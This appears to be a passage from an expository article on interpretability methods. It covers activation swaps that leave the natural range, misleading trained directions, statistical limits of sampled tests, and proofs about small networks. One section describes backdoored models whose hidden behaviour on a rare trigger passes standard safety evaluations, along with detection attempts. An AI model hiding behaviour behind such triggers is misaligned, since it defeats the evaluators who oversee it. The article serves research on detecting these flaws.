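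Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that such mixing, tried on enough pairs, produces activations outside the natural region unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also found that three common methods produce unnatural activations in practice: adding an average difference, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping along trained directions.

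*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations assembled from the features of a sparse autoencoder, unlike real activations, are not surrounded by regions where the output barely changes. A test that uses assembled activations may therefore make a network look more sensitive than it is on real inputs.

Leaving the natural range is harmless if later layers ignore the change, but it can also activate parts of the network that real inputs never use. Grant and colleagues give an example with an activation (a, b, c, d) and three ReLU units:

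unit 1 = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, b − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, a + b − c − d)

The network answers "A" if the total is positive and "B" otherwise. The average difference between the two classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last row of the table shows the first activation of class B with this difference added.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
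| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |

The answer changes from B to A, as a researcher testing this direction would hope, but entirely because of unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. Grant and colleagues also show that an alteration can change the answer in one context but not in another.

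A partial remedy is to train alignment maps with an objective that pulls altered activations towards natural ones. Adding this objective, with a small weight, to the usual one reduced divergence in a language model with 7 billion parameters without lowering accuracy. In a small synthetic task, maps trained only on a version of the new objective had a divergence of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for maps trained only on the usual one, and accuracy was about the same. The method does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. Its targets are averages of natural activations, and these averages may themselves be states that no input produces.

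### Inactive directions

Researchers who search for the direction with the largest effect are especially likely to find such pathways. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is

0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x.

h₁ varies but has no effect on the output, h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, and h₃ carries the signal. We can swap information from an input of 5 into a run on 1 along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The swap gives exactly the output for an input of 5 without changing h₃, because it uses the variation in h₁ to activate h₂.

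Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name over the other one a swap removed. Swapping the whole hidden activation of one feed-forward layer gave −8%, which means that the preference grew slightly. A trained direction within that activation removed 46.7%. When they excluded the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, the figure fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with 140.7% before the exclusion and 127.5% after it. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

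In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion, because a genuine variable can also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. They apply the check to h₃ in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. After the exclusion, a swap from 5 into 1 raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

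That figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. By the same calculation, the misleading direction would keep 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one. If both remaining parts are rescaled to length 1, both directions keep their full effect. Either way, the check cannot identify the misleading direction in this network.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because swaps along the trained feed-forward direction changed the predicted name only 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues argue that a partial shift still matters, since several parts of a network often contribute to one answer and three shifts of this size would reliably change it. In another experiment, on factual recall, they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction may only copy the answer and is unlikely to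 work for other facts.

To test this problem in a case where the answer is known, Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in pretrained language models that stay inactive on every test prompt. On a task about gender, 81–100% of the successful swaps found by distributed alignment search worked mainly through the planted pathways. The search still succeeded when Liu kept it away from the directions the model actually uses. This shows that a trained intervention will use such pathways if they exist, but not how common they are in ordinary models.

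*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) measures how often swapping a trained direction has more effect than swapping the whole activation. Suppose the output is h₁ − h₂, the recipient is (0, 0) and the donor is (3, 1). Swapping both numbers changes the output by 2, while swapping only h₁ changes it by 3, because h₂ stays at 0 and nothing is subtracted. More generally, for small changes, the effects of parts at right angles add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have more effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect.

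Across six small language models, swapping activations only along a trained direction had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and position in the sentence. For one word in a film review, swapping the whole activation moved the answer 9% as far as replacing the whole input did, while swapping along a trained direction moved it 86% as far. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the directions to match the effect of the whole swap instead of maximising the probability of the donor's answer, most of the extra effect disappeared, so the training objective was responsible for much of it.

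These results mainly cast doubt on claims that a network uses a distinction. If swapping a whole activation between prompts doesn't change the output, but swapping only its component along a trained direction does, the network may still not use the distinction on real inputs. Whole swaps test this better because the network produces the donor activation when it runs on the donor prompt. However, the activations at other positions come from a different prompt, and there may be no input that produces the combination.

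## From the cases tested to the cases not tested

The rules of Pac-Man apply in every state, so dropping the facing direction from the path problem is safe in all 74 trillion world states, including those the program will never visit. Nobody can tell from a network's weights which distinctions are safe to drop, so researchers usually test swaps on some pairs of inputs and infer the results for the rest.

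### What a run of clean swaps supports

A swap fails if it changes the output by more than the tolerance. Suppose each swap fails independently with probability p. The probability that n swaps all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If all n swaps pass, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

After 3,000 clean swaps, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes 3 million clean swaps. Markovian Circuit Tracing used up to 48 pairs per network, and 48 clean swaps would only rule out failure rates above about 6%.

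The swaps have to be independent. Pairing 100 prompts in every possible way gives 4,950 pairs, which seems to put the failure rate below 0.06%. But suppose one prompt in 50 causes every swap that involves it to fail. There is a 13% chance that the 100 prompts include no such prompt, in which case all 4,950 swaps would pass even though about 4% of pairs in general would fail.

The test inputs must also be new. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, searched a model the size of GPT-2 small for a circuit, a small set of the model's parts and connections, that chooses the right closing bracket. One circuit was correct on all 256 prompts used to select it. The 3/n rule would suggest a failure rate below 1.2%, but the circuit failed on 9 of 256 fresh prompts, or 3.5%. Selecting a circuit on 512 prompts reduced this to one failure in 256.

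Even when the inputs are independent and fresh, the limit applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the sample. For example, results from swaps between English prompts give no limit on failures in Greek.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) found failures that sampled tests had missed in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*. They used transformers designed so that researchers can extract the computation as Python code. One program had to label each number in a list with how often it occurs, and it was correct on every sampled test. But given seven copies of the number 4, it counted seven and output six, because its training examples had never required the answer seven. The program discarded the distinction between six and seven only at the last step.

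The researchers then tested another model of the same design on all 335,922 possible inputs. It failed on 42, and in each of these, one number appeared six or seven times. That is about one failure in 8,000 inputs, so a random sample of 3,000 would have had a 69% chance of missing every failure. After the researchers added training examples with larger counts, five retrained models answered every input correctly.

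### A difference that matters only on a rare trigger

Someone can also deliberately train a model to be inconsistent. Suppose each document has one of a million codes, and the model is trained to behave differently for just one of them. Swapping activations between documents with any two of the other codes changes nothing, so the model appears to ignore the code. The correct grouping has two classes, the special code and all the others, but the test finds only one. A random sample of 3,000 documents has a 0.3% chance of including the special code. Partition refinement would have separated the special code because it examines every state.

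*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) warns that models with such triggers can pass standard safety evaluations, and that the trigger can be an ordinary-looking detail of the context. Measurements inside the model may help. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 report that linear probes could detect when a model was about to switch to its hidden behaviour. The examples used to fit the probes contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. But such a probe scores one input at a time, so although it can raise an alarm when a trigger appears, it doesn't show in advance which inputs to test.

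*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search for suspicious prompts. In a model built on Llama-2-7B, the prompts the search ranked highest were closely related to the trigger, but none of them set off the hidden behaviour. Checking only the model's outputs on those prompts would therefore have missed it.

Triggers may not look unusual inside a model either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied harmless triggers that make a model switch languages. The triggers seemed to work through components that the model already used to represent the output language, which could defeat methods that look for anomalies. In all these experiments, researchers knew that the model had a trigger. A negative result on a model with an unknown history would be much harder to interpret.

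### A new question can split a class

A programmer sets a search program's goal test in advance. If the programmer changes the test, for example by requiring Pac-Man to finish facing north, it may no longer be safe to merge the same states. Users of a language model can ask a new question at any time, so two activations that led to the same answers throughout a test may lead to different answers to the next question.

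In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, for example, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. While a model processed one sentence of a prompt, they altered the updates its layers added to the residual stream. They either added random noise or used *dropout*, which sets randomly chosen entries to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate.

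In one test, the prompt contained the same sentence twice, with one copy altered, and the model had to say which. All the models reached about 80% accuracy or more, and most reached 100%. In another test, the prompt contained a single sentence, and the model had to say whether it had been altered. When it hadn't been, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths used, most models answered "yes" to at least 66% of sentences altered with dropout and at least 95.9% of those altered with noise. The models still mostly answered "no" to questions such as whether an English sentence was in French, so the alterations didn't simply make them agree with everything.

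To check whether the same alterations affected ordinary answers, the researchers asked easy questions, such as which of two sentences was about animals. Each model had a range of alteration strengths at which it located the altered sentence more often than chance and still answered at least 95% of the easy questions correctly. In that range, the altered and unaltered activations were nearly interchangeable for answering the easy questions, but not for answering the question about the alteration.

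However, the models' ordinary output had changed. Fornasiere and colleagues measured the probability that the models gave to the sentence itself and found that, in most models, altering the second copy of a repeated sentence made its words more probable. The comprehension questions were too easy to reveal this change, and each had only two possible answers. The activations therefore did not meet the definition of equivalence, which requires the same output distribution for every continuation, including untested questions.

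### Attempts to cover every input

Judging a network from a sample of inputs means assuming that they represent the rest. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to replace this assumption with deductions from the network's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a network that takes 100 bits but whose output depends only on the first ten. Once an explanation establishes that the other 90 don't matter, inputs that differ only in those bits can be merged, and testing one input for each of the 1,024 settings of the first ten bits covers all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs.

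In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how accurate small transformers are over all their inputs. Each of the 151 transformers had one layer and had to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, which gives about 16.8 million inputs. They found that the models attend far more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to, while the order of the numbers hardly matters. They used this explanation to write shorter proofs, with the following average results.

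| Method | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of up to three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because the explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights. A proof has to assume that these irregularities combine in the worst possible way, just as the error limits for merged neurons assume the worst case. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key challenge for the method.

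Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the same approach to networks with one hidden layer. The networks were trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and ran three times as fast as checking every input. Proofs based on explanations from two earlier studies gave no useful guarantee, which exposed gaps in those explanations.

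Formal verification tools take a more general approach. They translate a network and a required property into mathematical constraints, then either prove the property or look for a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares such tools on speed and how well they scale. Running time can rise steeply with the length of the input. In one of the tasks studied by Lee and colleagues, a solver took about 100 minutes to check inputs of length seven and had not finished those of length eight after eight hours.

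For larger models, researchers have tried to prove narrower claims. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let every entry of a prompt's embeddings vary by a small amount, then tried to prove that an attention head would keep attending most to the same token. The table gives their results for the second layer of two models. The last column is an upper limit on the true share, because their search may have missed some counterexamples.

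| Model | Parameters | Proved stable | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 41.1% | 90.9% |

Each case took about 45 minutes in the larger model. Beyond the first layer, the calculation also relies on an error term that the researchers estimated from samples and then enlarged for safety. For GPT-2 small, they showed on 45 of 50 prompts that the top next token would stay ahead of the other leading candidates, but on only 20 that it would stay ahead of every other token in the vocabulary.

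The variations were also small, at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. No other prompt is that close, so such a result cannot show that a model ignores the difference between two real prompts.

To prove a result about real prompts, Somani removed the model's normalization steps, replaced an attention head with a short program and adjusted how the program's result fed into the rest of the model. The resulting circuit chose correctly between a single and a double closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, and differences irrelevant to the choice had no effect. A solver found a counterexample outside the list.

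The largest model in this group is TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters. *BlockCert* (2025) measures the errors of simplified versions of the model's blocks on selected prompts and combines them into a limit on the overall error, but explicitly doesn't claim that this limit holds for all inputs. Guarantees for every possible input still exist only for tiny networks with small tasks.

An estimate that falls short of proof could still detect failures too rare for sampling to find. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method for estimating a network's average output from its weights without running it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also sometimes estimate an event's probability to within 30% when the event was 100 times too rare to measure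 by sampling with similar computation. But these networks had random weights, and ARC has not yet extended the method to trained ones.

### "The model ignores the applicant's name"

Suppose an employer screens job applications with a language model that outputs "invite" or "reject". Someone tests the model and reports that it ignores the applicant's name. We have to specify five things to make this claim testable.

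| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Layer and position | after layer 20, at the last token of the prompt |
| Inputs | pairs of English applications for warehouse jobs, identical except for the first name, with names from a list of 500 |
| Output | the probability of "invite" |
| Horizon | the next token only |
| Tolerance | 1 percentage point |

The claim then becomes that, for at least 99.9% of these pairs, replacing one prompt's last-token activation after layer 20 with the other's changes the probability that the next token is "invite" by at most 1 percentage point. If 3,000 pairs drawn independently at random all pass, they support this claim with 95% confidence.

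Swapping the activation at the last token leaves the original name in the prompt, and later layers can still use the activations at the name's position. So the tester should also change the name in the text and compare the answers. Both tests are needed, because a name could have two effects on the answer that cancel when the text changes but not when a single activation does.

The tolerance needs to reflect what is at stake. A tolerance of 0.05 nats of KL divergence would let the probability of "invite" rise from 50% to 65%, which is a divergence of only 0.047. Even a tolerance of 1 percentage point may be too loose if the changes all go the same way. If certain names lower the probability by 0.9 points every time, every pair passes, but 100,000 applicants with those names would receive about 900 fewer invitations. The tester should therefore also report the average change for each group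 of names.

The claim also doesn't cover names outside the list, other jobs or the reasons the model might give for its answer. If the employer asks the model to write to the successful applicants, the model will need their names.

For a limited set of applications, the tester could avoid sampling altogether. Somani defines invariance over a fixed set of inputs D as

R(x, x′) implies d(x) = d(x′), for all x and x′ in D,

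where d is the model's decision and R holds when two inputs differ only in an irrelevant detail, which here is the name. Comparing probabilities gives a stricter test than comparing decisions. With 200 applications and 500 names, the tester would run 100,000 prompts and find the highest and lowest probability of "invite" for each application. If these never differ by more than 1 percentage point, the model's answers ignore the name to within that tolerance for all 200 applications, with no sampling error.
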